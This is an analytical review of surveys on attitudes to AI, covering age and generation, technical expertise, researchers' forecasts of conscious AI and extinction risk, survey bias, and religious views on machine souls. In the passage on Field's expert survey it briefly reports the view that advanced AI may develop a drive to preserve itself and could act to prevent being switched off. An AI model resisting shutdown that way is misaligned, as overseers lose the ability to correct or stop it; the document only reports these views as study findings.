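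These results are compatible with YouGov's, because support for AI, the importance people place on regulating it, and fear of extinction are different attitudes. A retired person in 2018 could think AI unnecessary and want firm rules for it without believing that it would kill everyone, and a student could be enthusiastic about AI and afraid of where it leads. Whether older people are more worried about AI therefore depends on which attitude is measured. The surveys were also five years apart, and ChatGPT came out in between.

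In the Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, Park (2026) reports that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and that concern was rising among young adults, who feared it would take jobs. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, people under 38 were the age group most in favor of developing AI. Few people belong to both groups of young adults, since anyone aged 22 or over in 2018 had turned 30 by 2026. The Pew result isn't about extinction, so it can't show whether YouGov's two-to-one gap still exists.

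### Why the young were more afraid of extinction

General pessimism fits the 2023 figures best. Early in the April poll, before naming any cause, YouGov asked people how concerned they were about the end of the human race. Among those under 30, 62% were at least somewhat concerned, compared with 29% of those 65 and over. The figures for AI were almost identical. The age gap was about as wide for asteroid impacts, alien invasion, acts of God, climate change and a global inability to have children. Young people have no special information about asteroids, so much of the age gap on AI probably has little to do with AI.

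Pessimism isn't the whole explanation, because the young worry more than the old about nearly everything except nuclear weapons and world war, which concerned both groups equally. This may be because people who grew up during the Cold War learned to fear nuclear weapons early and never stopped. If so, those who were teenagers when ChatGPT came out may stay afraid of AI as they get older.

The young also have more years of life to lose, which would explain why YouGov found a wider age gap in concern than in how likely people thought extinction was. But a 25-year-old has as much to lose from nuclear war as from AI, and the gap disappears for nuclear war. The two age groups also disagreed about the odds, with 30% of those under 30 thinking humanity at least somewhat likely to end within the next decade, compared with 13% of those 65 and over. Most 65-year-olds can expect to live for another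 decade. The disagreement narrowed over longer periods.

Greater use of AI among younger people can explain only part of the age gap. In the same poll, 63% of people who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Even if everyone under 30 had been a frequent user and nobody over 65 had ever tried AI, this 26-point difference would not fully account for the 30-point gap between the age groups. Actual use differs much less by age, so it explains less of the gap, and using AI may not cause concern at all. In the 2024 AIMS analysis, younger people saw slightly more threat than older people with similar exposure to AI.

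AI use has also spread. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that in May 2026, 65% of American adults had used a chatbot or similar tool in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025, with growth in every demographic group. Among adults without a job, many of whom are retired, 49% used one weekly. If use made people afraid of extinction, older people's concern should have risen too, and the age gap should be narrower now than in 2023.

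Stories about AI explain beliefs about AI minds better than they explain beliefs about danger. In the 2021 wave, Pauketat and colleagues found that frequent exposure to AI predicted moral consideration for it, but owning an AI device didn't. Their exposure score averages how often people interact with AI and how often they read or watch material about it, from films to academic papers. In the pooled 2021 and 2023 data, the score correlated at 0.40 with mind perception but only −0.08 with perceived threat. If younger people watch and read more about AI, that could help explain why they see more mind in it, but not why they see more threat, because people with more exposure saw slightly less. The score also can't separate stories from use, because it averages the two questions, which correlate at 0.57.

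Unfamiliarity with technology could explain why older people were more wary of developing AI in 2018. But if it were the main cause, they should have been most wary of high-level machine intelligence, the least familiar technology in the survey. Older groups were no less supportive of it than the young, except perhaps for those aged 38 to 53. When Zhang and Dafoe compared people with the same level of support for AI in general, those over 72 differed significantly from the young in their support for high-level machine intelligence, apparently by supporting it more. The rising concern among young adults in the Pew data is also hard to explain this way, since they grew up with the technology.

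### Age, generation and period

Zhang and Dafoe describe the coefficients for the same groups in two ways. The chapter on general attitudes compares Millennials with Generation X and Baby Boomers, while the appendix compares people under 38 with those aged 38 to 53 and 54 to 72. These descriptions imply different predictions. If the difference in views comes from age, today's young people will come to think like today's older people as they age. If it comes from generation, meaning the years in which people were born and grew up, they will keep their views, and national opinion will change as they replace their elders. Views can also change through period effects, which are events that affect everyone at once, such as the release of ChatGPT.

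One survey can't separate age from generation, because everyone's birth year is the survey year minus their age (give or take a birthday). Suppose each extra year of age adds *a* to a person's concern, and each later year of birth adds *g*. Then

concern = *a* × age + *g* × birth year
= (*a* − *g*) × age + *g* × survey year

Suppose concern changes by *a* points with each year of age and by *g* points with each later year of birth. From a single survey we can estimate only the difference *a* − *g*, because people who are a year older were also born a year earlier. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, concern fell by 30 percentage points between groups about 50 years apart, or 0.6 points per year of age. Three explanations fit this result equally well. People might become less concerned as they get older (*a* = −0.6, *g* = 0). Ageing might make no difference, while each later year of birth adds 0.6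 points of concern (*a* = 0, *g* = 0.6). Ageing could even make people more worried, if each later year of birth adds 0.8 points (*a* = 0.2, *g* = 0.8).

Repeating the survey adds information, but it also adds an unknown. If events add *p* to everyone's concern each year, the formula becomes

concern = (*a* − *g*) × age + (*p* + *g*) × survey year

which has two measurable slopes for three unknown quantities. Interviewing the same people every year wouldn't solve this, because they would age exactly as fast as the calendar moved. Researchers have to add an assumption from outside the data, or look for something other than a steady trend, such as a jump in one year or a group of birth years that stands apart from its neighbours.

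The AIMS waves are still useful because they cover five years in which there was a lot of news about AI but little time for generational change. The share of people who think AI may harm future generations rose by 13 points between 2021 and 2026. Even if *g* were as high as 0.6 points a year, generational change would account for only 3 of those points, so most of the rise must be a period effect. The evidence is even clearer for mind perception. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports a significant increase between 2021 and 2023, but by 2026 the ratings for feelings and emotions had returned to their 2021 levels, which is too quick a reversal for generational change to explain.

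Belief that sentient AI already exists barely changed, going from 18% to 17%, so *p* + *g*, the combined effect of events and birth year, is close to zero. If events have not moved this belief (*p* = 0), then birth year doesn't matter either, and any difference between young and old is due to age. That assumption is questionable, because publicity about AI may have made people more sceptical while later generations became more inclined to believe, and the two effects would cancel out. The estimate is also imprecise, since the 1-point change has a margin of error of about 3 points, or 0.6 points a year, which is as large as the slope in YouGov's poll. Ten more years of AIMS data would narrow that margin considerably.

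AIMS could also show whether perceived threat rose equally at every age. Pew's finding about young adults suggests that it may not have, and if the age gap is changing, no single coefficient describes it. But AIMS could detect only a large difference. About 270 people under 35 took part in 2021, and about 380 did in 2026 if their share was similar to 2024. With groups that small, perceived threat would have to rise roughly 10 points more among people under 35 than among people over 55 for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

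Researchers comparing survey waves also need to keep the mix of ages constant. According to Pauketat and colleagues, 45% of the 2021 sample was 55 or older, compared with 39% in 2023. If older people see less mind in AI, the unweighted average for perceived mind would have risen a little even if nobody's opinion had changed. Weighting to the census removes that effect, as does a regression that includes both age and year. However, the regression's age coefficient still combines the effects of growing older and of having been born earlier.

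## Technical background and expertise

Younger people use AI more than older people do, so a survey that compares age groups may partly be comparing levels of technical experience. Technical background can mean a computing degree, coding experience, published research on AI, or heavy use of AI tools, and each goes with different opinions. Programmers support AI development more than other people do, and frequent chatbot users attribute more consciousness to chatbots. AI researchers expect conscious AI at about the same date as the public does, and their estimates of the danger range from almost zero to near certainty.

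### Degrees, code and everyday use

Zhang and Dafoe asked about degrees and programming separately in their June 2018 survey for GovAI. Americans with programming experience scored 0.30 (± 0.12) standard deviations higher on support for developing AI than otherwise similar people without that experience. That would put the typical programmer at about the 62nd percentile of non-programmers. The difference for a computing or engineering degree was only 0.05 (± 0.18), which could easily be zero.

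The degree looks unimportant partly because the regression compares people with the same programming experience, so the 0.05 is what a degree adds for someone who already writes code. Most computing graduates write code, and one who does would score about 0.35 higher than a person with neither the degree nor the experience.

Zhang and Dafoe asked how important it is to manage bias in hiring software. Graduates in computing or engineering rated the problem 0.35 points less important than other people did (± 0.20), a gap as large as the one between people under 38 and those aged 54 to 72. Programming experience made almost no difference (a coefficient of −0.01). Perhaps people who trained as engineers expect engineers to fix such faults, but Zhang and Dafoe didn't ask respondents for their reasons. The question wasn't about extinction or consciousness, so these results don't show what programmers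 or graduates think about either.

Everyday use is the loosest of the four measures. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025. Among those who used chatbots at least weekly, 64% said they used them very often for practical tasks such as writing text or looking up facts. But 31% also used them for personal and emotional support, and a quarter held deep or meaningful conversations with them at least occasionally. Better-educated people used chatbots more for practical tasks, but not for social ones. A programmer who has a chatbot check code every day and a widower who talks to one every evening would both count as daily users, but they may form very different ideas of what a chatbot is.

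Widespread use of chatbots hasn't settled people's feelings about the risks either. In the same sample, 77% felt enthusiastic about chatbots' possible benefits and 70% worried about their possible risks, so at least 47% felt both. The sample probably overstates how much the British use AI, because Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific. About 93% of their respondents had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC that they cite.

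### Do regular users see more consciousness?

The best-known evidence that they do comes from a study of 300 US residents that Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming published in April 2024. According to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, the respondents described how often they used AI, read a short description of ChatGPT, and then answered questions about whether it could have mental states. Most were willing to attribute "some possibility of phenomenal consciousness", meaning subjective experience, to language models, according to the abstract reprinted by Ethical Psychology (2024). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the sample as representative of the United States and adds that more frequent AI users attributed more consciousness to the models.

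The Live Science headline overstates the result. Colombatto and Fleming sampled residents rather than users, and most respondents saw only some possibility of consciousness.

*Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025) found the same pattern with knowledge as well as use. People's ratings of how likely AI is to be conscious correlated at 0.34 with their prior knowledge of language models and at 0.31 with how often they used chatbots. The published significance levels imply a sample of only about 120 people, so the true correlation with knowledge could be anything from about 0.17 to 0.49. It is almost certainly above zero, but it would still leave most of the variation between people unexplained.

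Using a chatbot may change people's minds, but a correlation found in two studies doesn't show that it does. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* describes experiments in which people attributed more experience to chatbots whose text had an emotional tone, mentioned a personal past or admitted to possible error, as in "I might be wrong". Heavy users read a lot of such text. But people who already sense a mind in a chatbot may also enjoy talking to it more and use it more often. Following the same people over time would help separate these explanations, and the University of Waterloo announcement of Colombatto and Fleming's study lists that among the questions for future research.

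The national trend suggests that using AI does not make people much more likely to believe that sentient AI exists. Most American adults have become weekly users since the first AIMS wave, yet the share who hold this belief has stayed flat. News coverage could have offset an effect of use by making people more sceptical, but the two effects would have had to be almost equal.

Prolific users had more experience of talking to AI than AIMS respondents but were less likely to think that sentient AI existed, which is also the opposite of what a link between familiarity and belief would predict. In the May 2024 survey by Dreksler and colleagues, how often members of the public used generative AI did not significantly predict when they expected AI with subjective experience. That question was about the future and Colombatto and Fleming's was about the present, so the results don't contradict each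 other, but they suggest that the link is weaker or narrower than the two familiarity studies imply.

One reason may be that using a chatbot gives people evidence about some of its mental capacities and hardly any about others. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) distinguishes attributions of experience, such as emotions, from attributions of intelligence, such as reasoning and planning. After a few hundred conversations, a person knows fairly well how good a chatbot is at reasoning but little more than they did at the start about whether it feels anything.

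### What AI researchers expect

Researchers who build and study AI systems know much more than regular users about how they work. Dreksler and colleagues drew their sample of researchers from people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They chose 10,550 of them at random and emailed an invitation that said only that the survey was about AI, so people could not decide whether to take part based on their views on machine consciousness. Each respondent received a $50 voucher. The surveys of researchers and the public both ran from 8 to 30 May 2024.

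Of the 582 researchers, 78% worked in universities and 18% in industry. Among those who gave an academic rank, 42% were PhD students. Of the whole sample, 60% were aged 26 to 35 and 85% were men. The survey's "AI researchers" were therefore mostly young male academics, and few of them trained the largest commercial models.

The table compares their median forecasts with the public's. The last column comes from a 2025 survey by Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad, which Dreksler and colleagues summarise. It covered 67 experts in digital minds (computer systems with subjective experience), AI research and policy, forecasting, or philosophy and cognitive science.

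| Median forecast for AI with subjective experience | AI researchers, May 2024 | American public, May 2024 | Specialists, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already exists in 2024 | 1% | 5% | not asked |
| Exists by 2030 | not asked | not asked | 20% |
| Exists by 2034 | 25% | 30% | not asked |
| Year by which the chance reaches 50% | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 |
| Exists by 2100 | 70% | 60% | 65% |
| Will never exist, or is impossible | 10% | 25% | 10% |

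All three groups gave 2050 as the date when the odds reach 50%. The exact match means little because people tend to guess round numbers. For a more careful comparison, Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's forecasts, which let them combine the answers to their two forms of the question. The 50% dates for researchers and the public did not differ significantly.

The two groups did differ on whether an AI system will ever have subjective experience. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that none ever will, and the median member of the public gave 25%. The averages were closer, at 29% and 37%, but the difference was still statistically significant. Technical expertise seems to make people less likely to rule out conscious AI, without making them expect it any sooner.

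Answers varied far more within each group than between the two. For 2100, the middle half of the researchers' answers ranged from 30% to 95%, and the middle half of the public's from 24% to 95%. Both groups' median confidence in their forecasts was just above 50 on a scale from 0 to 100.

Although the figure for 2024 was 1%, the researchers' average was 12%, because a quarter of them gave at least 10%. Before they had seen the survey's full definition of subjective experience, 17% of researchers and 18% of the public said that an AI system more likely than not already had it. The researchers, who publish at the main AI conferences, were thus no more sceptical than the public on this question. The public's figure is close to the AIMS result on whether sentient AI exists.

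*Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* uses Lemoine's claim about LaMDA to argue that technical expertise doesn't stop people mistaking fluent conversation for consciousness. One engineer's case can show only that an expert can make this mistake. The 17% of researchers are better evidence, though some of them may have had a considered theory of consciousness under which current systems are conscious, rather than being misled by fluent conversation.

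Asked in what year AI would more likely than not have emotions, 52% of the public chose "never", compared with 26% of researchers. Almost nobody in either group thought that AI already had emotions. But researchers were less likely than the public to think that AI already had intelligence (40% compared with 59%), which the survey defined as the ability to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments.

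Researchers are evidently as sensitive to wording as the public is, and they were much more cautious when questions mentioned suffering. About half of them also answered questions about "suffering sentient AI", meaning an advanced system that can feel pain. Two thirds thought that it could become a reality, but their median estimate of its chance was zero for 2024 and 40% for 2100. The 2100 figure was 30 percentage points below their forecast for subjective experience, even though the definition of subjective experience had included pleasure and pain.

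What people count as a sign of consciousness also depends on their technical background. Dreksler and colleagues asked researchers and the public which of 13 tasks an AI would need subjective experience to do as well as a skilled human. Among the public, 68% thought an AI would need it to work as a therapist and 61% to be a fair judge, compared with 43% and 33% of researchers. No more than half of researchers thought it was necessary for any of the tasks. Researchers are thus less likely than the public to conclude that an excellent AI therapist feels something.

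Each group thought the other expected conscious AI sooner than it did. Researchers guessed that the public's median estimate of the chance of conscious AI by 2034 would be 50%, but it was 30%. The public guessed 50% for the researchers, whose median was 25%. The typical researcher, at least in May 2024, did not believe AI was close to becoming conscious.

Researchers who used generative AI more tended to give earlier forecasts. Those who used it more than once a day gave 2043 as their median year for a 50% chance, while those who had tried it once or twice and stopped gave 2088. Only 27 people were in the second group. Dreksler and colleagues also present the analysis as exploratory, since they tested many relationships and expected some to appear by chance. But the medians fall fairly steadily as use increases, which is some reason to take the result seriously.

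### Philosophers and consciousness scientists

AI researchers know how the systems work, but they have no special training in consciousness. Philosophers and consciousness scientists do, and Dreksler and colleagues review earlier surveys of these experts. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, only 3% accepted or leaned towards the view that AI systems of the time were conscious.

Among the philosophers, the share who said future systems could be conscious was 12 points larger than the share who said they couldn't. Among the American public, the gap was 10 points in the 2024 AIMS wave. The questions and years were different, and a philosopher who declines to take a side may have better reasons than a member of the public who ticks "not sure". But a career in philosophy doesn't seem to move people decisively in either direction.

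Consciousness scientists are more inclined to think machines could be conscious. About two thirds of the people surveyed at a conference on consciousness in 2018 and 2019 thought that machines such as robots could be conscious, either then or in the future. We can't tell from the answers how many had the future in mind, and the surveys predate ChatGPT. Caviola and Saad's specialists went further, giving a median 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle.

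These groups are partly self-selected. Few people build a career on digital minds if they think such minds are impossible, so a panel of specialists will lean towards thinking them possible even if studying the subject never changed anybody's view. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of people who attend conferences on consciousness. The AI researchers are better evidence in this respect because most of them work on something else.

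### Experts on danger

AI experts are much more optimistic than the public about AI's overall effects. The Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 US-based AI experts between August and October the same questions, and published the comparison in April 2025. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Only 15% of the experts felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 51% of the public did.

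Experts may still think a catastrophe is possible, just as a person can expect a new drug to do far more good than harm while thinking it has a small chance of killing the patient.

Half of the AI researchers in the largest survey on the subject put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species at 5% or more. In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, approached about 20,000 people who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. Their estimates cover both extinction and futures in which people survive but permanently lose control.

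The researchers disagreed more than the median of 5% suggests. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. If both figures describe the same question, about half the researchers put the risk at 5% or lower, and only about one in ten put it between 5% and 10%.

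Some researchers objected to the survey's questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey and declined to answer it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. Some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that can outperform a human at every possible task, which not every AI researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

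His point about the assumption is a good one, because the assumption can greatly change the answer. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that such a machine will ever exist and a 25% risk of catastrophe if it does. Their overall estimate is 5%, but if asked to assume the machine exists, they will answer 25%. Quoting the 25% without the condition overstates their overall estimate by a factor of five.

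However, Dietterich goes too far in suggesting that any result would be alarming. Researchers could have answered zero, and the result would have been reassuring if nearly all of them had. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it because the questions did not specify how extinction would come about. I think this criticism damages the number more than the survey. One respondent's 5% might be for an engineered pandemic and another's for machines that seize power, and these call for different precautions. Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risk carefully before they answered. If he is right, the result measures how worried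 AI researchers are and is weak evidence of how dangerous AI is.

### Does knowledge change beliefs?

Field tried to explain why experts disagree so widely about the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, has put it at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, considers it effectively zero. Field emailed 1,090 people who had published on machine learning, studied it at graduate level or worked in it, and 111 replied. The survey took place in June 2024 or later, because one of the texts respondents read during it came out that month.

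Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and their answers formed two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the other cluster saw AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

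Many people didn't fit into either cluster. While 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that those risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since people can exaggerate a risk that still deserves attention.

Field also tested whether respondents knew AI safety terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, while almost everyone knew what logistic regression was. (Field's summary says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, which can't be right if the other 37% knew at least a little about it.) The respondents least worried about catastrophe were the least familiar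 with the safety concepts.

Field concludes that communication about AI safety should start with explaining the concepts. That assumes that knowledge produces worry, but the data fit just as well with worry leading people to seek knowledge. People who worry about AI read about it, and the literature they find is largely written by others who worry about it. Someone who can define "coherent extrapolated volition", another term on the list, has almost certainly spent time in that literature. Similarly, people who know a lot of theology are more likely to believe in God, but few would infer that atheists disbelieve because nobody has explained the doctrine to them.

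Still, not knowing the arguments can't be a good reason to reject them. If a researcher says that we can always switch off a misbehaving AI, but has never encountered the argument that a capable system might have reason to prevent it, their confidence deserves little weight. Some sceptics, such as LeCun, know the arguments and remain unconvinced. We can't tell from Field's survey how many of the others would also remain unconvinced if they learned the arguments.

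Much of the difference between professions probably comes from who chooses to enter them. On the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Someone who thought the risks were overstated would be unlikely to become a safety researcher. Safety researchers were also more willing to accept that some AIs may deserve moral concern (4.29, compared with 3.29 for academics and 3.21 for industry), a belief that their job doesn't obviously require. But their averages are all multiples of a seventh, which suggests that they come from seven people. Most of the safety researchers Field contacted had been through the same fellowship in Cambridge, so they may well have influenced one another too.

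Surveys of how much AI researchers use AI have the same weakness. Researchers who use generative AI every day expect conscious AI sooner, perhaps because its abilities impress them, but people who were impressed from the start would also use it more. Only repeated interviews with the same researchers, or an experiment that gave some of them new information, could show which comes first.

### Who replies and who pays

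About 6% of the researchers invited to Dreksler's survey took part, compared with 10% for Field's and 14% for AI Impacts'. A low response rate biases the results only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. The bias can be large when a survey's subject affects who replies, as it did with Dietterich, who dropped out after reading the questions.

Half of the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey put the risk at 5% or more. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to reply as the rest, they would make up a third of the field. For them to make up only a tenth, they would need to have been nine times as likely to reply. Self-selection could therefore have substantially inflated the share of worried researchers, but they would be a fringe only if it were implausibly strong.

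Seniority may matter too. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey because she generally doesn't answer strangers' emails asking her to do more work. She told Scientific American that such surveys probably attract junior people who get fewer emails. The large share of PhD students in the May 2024 survey is consistent with that. Mitchell also pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences, whose participants may be more concerned with discrimination or surveillance than with extinction.

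Critics have also questioned these surveys' funding. AI Impacts has received funds from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, both of which support work on existential risk from AI. Dreksler and colleagues list among their funders Longview Philanthropy and the Long Term Future Fund, which is part of Effective Altruism Funds. Funders can influence which questions researchers ask, and others might not have paid for a survey about extinction. They have less influence over the answers, and the median estimate of 1% does not make conscious AI look imminent.

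Commercial interest could push industry opinion the other way, because people whose salaries depend on selling AI have a reason to think it safe. Field's industry respondents were the most likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but there were only about 14 of them, and the difference between them and the academics is small enough to be chance. Safety researchers also have a stake, since their jobs depend on there being a risk to study.

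We can learn little from these surveys about the people closest to the newest systems. The warnings that made news in September 2026 came from insiders such as Jacob Coxon. Insiders have seen models and internal safety tests that academics haven't, which is a reason to listen to them. But people who resign in protest are bound to be more worried than the colleagues who stay, and those who stay have an interest in the company's success. Only a confidential survey of everyone at the companies could show which group's views are typical. Dreksler and colleagues, whose own sample included 94 people from industry of any kind, call for studies of researchers who develop the most advanced systems.

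## Religiosity

Religion could affect beliefs about both AI consciousness and AI danger, because many religions teach which beings have souls, and some teach how the world will end. In the surveys so far, religious and non-religious people hardly differ on whether a machine could one day have a soul. People who are more religious seem more anxious about AI, but they are also more willing to ask a chatbot for moral advice. People who think God will end the world react differently to global dangers than people who think humans will end it.

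Researchers measure religiosity by asking people about their affiliation (which religion they name as theirs), their practice (such as praying or going to services), the strength of their belief (how sure they are that God exists, or how religious they consider themselves), or their belief in particular doctrines (such as that scripture is literally true). Someone who identifies as Anglican may go to church only for weddings, and someone who belongs to no church may pray every night, so a poll that asks only about affiliation doesn't show how much people practice their religion.

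### Robot souls

*Spiritual Silicon* (Waite and Spencer, 2022) analyses a YouGov survey of 5,153 UK adults, conducted between 5 May and 13 June 2021. Theos, a Christian think tank, ran the project with the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion. Only 5% of people agreed that "one day robots will have a soul", while 75% disagreed and 20% took neither side or didn't know. Christians were the most likely to disagree, but they differed little from people of other religions or none. Confident believers in God were slightly more resistant to the idea than other people.

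Practice seems at first to matter more. Among people who prayed at least weekly, 80% rejected robot souls, compared with 74% of those who never prayed. Among frequent readers of holy texts, 85% did. But people who practise a religion are also more likely to have an opinion on the question, and that explains the whole gap:

| UK adults, May to June 2021 | Agree | Disagree | Neither, or don't know | Disagree, as a share of those taking a side |
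|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5% | 75% | 20% | 94% |
| Never pray | 5% | 74% | 21% | 94% |
| Pray at least weekly | 6% | 80% | 14% | 93% |
| Never read holy texts | 6% | 75% | 19% | 93% |
| Often read holy texts | 6% | 85% | 9% | 93% |

People who pray or read scripture are less likely to be undecided about whether robots have souls, probably because they have thought about souls before. Among people who take a side, they are as likely as others to reject the idea.

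Doctrine made more difference. Unexpectedly, 12% of people who believe that the Bible is the word of God and literally true agreed that robots will have souls, compared with 5% of those who think it inspired but not literal. Waite and Spencer suggest that literalists may think God can give a soul to anything God chooses. Only 169 people took the literal view, so the 12% represents about 20 people and has a margin of error of 5 points. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that wide, but Waite and Spencer compared many groups, so it could still be a false positive. The equivalent gap for the Qur'an was only 2 points (11% and 9%). Literal readers of the Bible were more opposed than others to giving robots human rights, so they don't seem to be friendlier to robots in general.

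People can deny that robots will have souls and still think machines could be conscious. Of those who definitely believed in life after death, 62% strongly disagreed that robots will have souls, as did 59% of those who definitely did not, compared with 51% of everyone. Believers may think that God gives souls only to humans. Atheists may think that nothing has a soul, including people, but also believe that a robot might one day feel pain. This may partly explain why so few Britons expected robot souls in 2021, while 35% of Americans in that year's AIMS wave thought AI could be sentient.

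Reported belief in human souls also depends heavily on the question's wording. Waite and Spencer cite a 2009 BBC survey in which 70% of people said they believed in the soul, and a 2016 YouGov survey in which 23% said they definitely believed in "an everlasting soul".

None of these comparisons controls for age. People under 40 were more open to robot souls, and British Christians are older on average than Britons with no religion, so age probably explains some of the small gap between Christians and other people.

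### Spirits in machines

American data also link religion to attitudes to AI, but the direction of the link is less clear. In the 2021 AIMS wave, Pauketat and colleagues found that religiosity predicted some of their outcomes, but less consistently than age or gender did. In the 2023 supplement on AI safety, being religious was one of the five traits that each predicted at least five of the eight scores. Three of those scores are about danger: perceived threat, existential risk, and caution about developing AI. The other five are about trust in AI, positive feelings towards it, the mind people see in language models, and how people should treat language models and other AIs. Being religious must have predicted at least two of those five. But Pauketat and colleagues don't say in their summary whether religious people scored higher or lower, so religious people may have seen either more or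 less mind in AI.

AIMS also measures techno-animism, the belief that machines can have spirits. In 2021 respondents rated two statements, one that artificial beings have a spirit in them and one that their spirits can interact with those of people and of things in nature. The scale is a shortened version of one in Pauketat and Anthis (2022), *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*. People who agreed more strongly with the statements gave AI more moral consideration, even in a regression that controlled for age, education, religion and other traits.

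Techno-animism predicted moral consideration more strongly and consistently than anthropomorphism did. This is surprising because the anthropomorphism questions include the extent to which the average robot has consciousness and the average digital simulation has emotions. One might expect answers to these questions to matter most to whether people think they can wrong a machine.

The question format may explain some of this. The techno-animism items and most of the moral consideration items are statements to agree or disagree with, whereas the anthropomorphism items are questions about "to what extent" a machine has some capacity. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, would therefore strengthen the link between techno-animism and moral consideration, but not the link with anthropomorphism.

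Techno-animism, the idea that technology can have a spirit, is distinct from religiosity. A devout Christian may find the idea of a spirit in a computer absurd or even blasphemous, while someone who never prays may half believe that their car has moods. Techno-animism also differs from anthropomorphism, since a spirit needn't be humanlike. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) describes experiments on how people react to AI that acts independently or has feelings. The researchers measured and controlled for both techno-animism and anthropomorphism so that existing beliefs about machines would not distort the results.

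### Do souls rule out conscious machines?

A common religious argument against machine consciousness is that people are conscious because God gives each of them an immaterial soul, and that machines aren't conscious because God doesn't give them souls.

*Religious People Shouldn't Deny AI Consciousness* agrees that the mind is not purely physical but replies that believing in souls does not settle which things have them. People who believe in immaterial souls are usually dualists, meaning they think mental states are different in kind from physical ones. To a dualist, a brain is a physical object that is not itself conscious but is connected to a conscious mind, and damage to the brain affects that mind. The essay argues that a computer's being physical therefore doesn't rule out its having a mind, because a brain is physical too.

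Dualists therefore need to explain which physical things have minds connected to them. One explanation is that laws link physical states to mental ones, for example a law that pain occurs whenever certain nerve fibres fire. These laws might depend on how a system processes information, in which case a computer that processed it in the right way would be conscious. Or they might depend on what the system is made of, in which case a silicon computer might not be conscious. People who think the mind is purely physical have much the same disagreement, so believing in souls does little to settle it.

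Some prominent dualists accept that AI could be conscious. David Chalmers, probably the best-known living philosopher who denies that consciousness is physical, argues that it is possible in principle. Brian Cutter, a Catholic philosopher who believes in immaterial souls, has defended the hypothesis that AI systems could have them.

A reader of the essay objected that, on the usual religious view, the brain doesn't produce consciousness. The soul comes from elsewhere and uses the brain to interact with the world. This view removes the laws but leaves the question of which bodies God gives souls to, and God could presumably choose a machine. Another comment quotes a similar point from Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science. He argued that building a thinking machine would no more usurp God's power to create souls than having children does, because in both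 cases people would only be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates".

Believers can defend the argument by adding a doctrine about what kinds of things can have souls. Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian whose account of the soul still shapes Catholic thought, held that a soul is what makes a body a living thing of its kind. Plants and animals have their own kinds of soul, but a bed or a statue has none, because a craftsman has only arranged materials that already existed. A computer seems to be like the bed in this respect. However, on this view animals can feel without the immortal soul that humans have, so the reason a computer can't feel would be that it isn't alive, not that it lacks an immortal soul.

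Some believers argue instead that AI can't be conscious because God made only humans in his image. But most of them think dogs feel pain, and dogs aren't made in God's image either. The essay also asks why, if God could use evolution to make beings in his image, he couldn't use neural network training.

I think the reply succeeds against the short argument, because belief in souls alone leaves open whether AI could be conscious. It is weaker against someone who holds a specific doctrine, such as Aquinas's, and has independent reasons for it. The reply also shows only that conscious AI is compatible with belief in souls, not that it is likely. According to the essay, current systems are probably not conscious, but future ones might be.

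The same author notes that AI can transform the world without being conscious, so believers who are sure it feels nothing have no reason to dismiss warnings about it.

### Anxiety about AI

In a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 32% of evangelical Christians in the United States strongly agreed that AI poses risks to humanity's future, compared with 24% of other Christians. These figures don't show whether religious people worry more about AI than non-religious people do.

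Politics may explain some of the gap. Many evangelicals vote Republican, and in the same poll people who voted for Donald Trump in 2020 were more likely than Joe Biden's voters to think AI could threaten humanity. But by September 2026, YouGov found liberals much more concerned than conservatives. If evangelicals' alarm was mainly political, it may now be weaker relative to other people's than it was in 2023.

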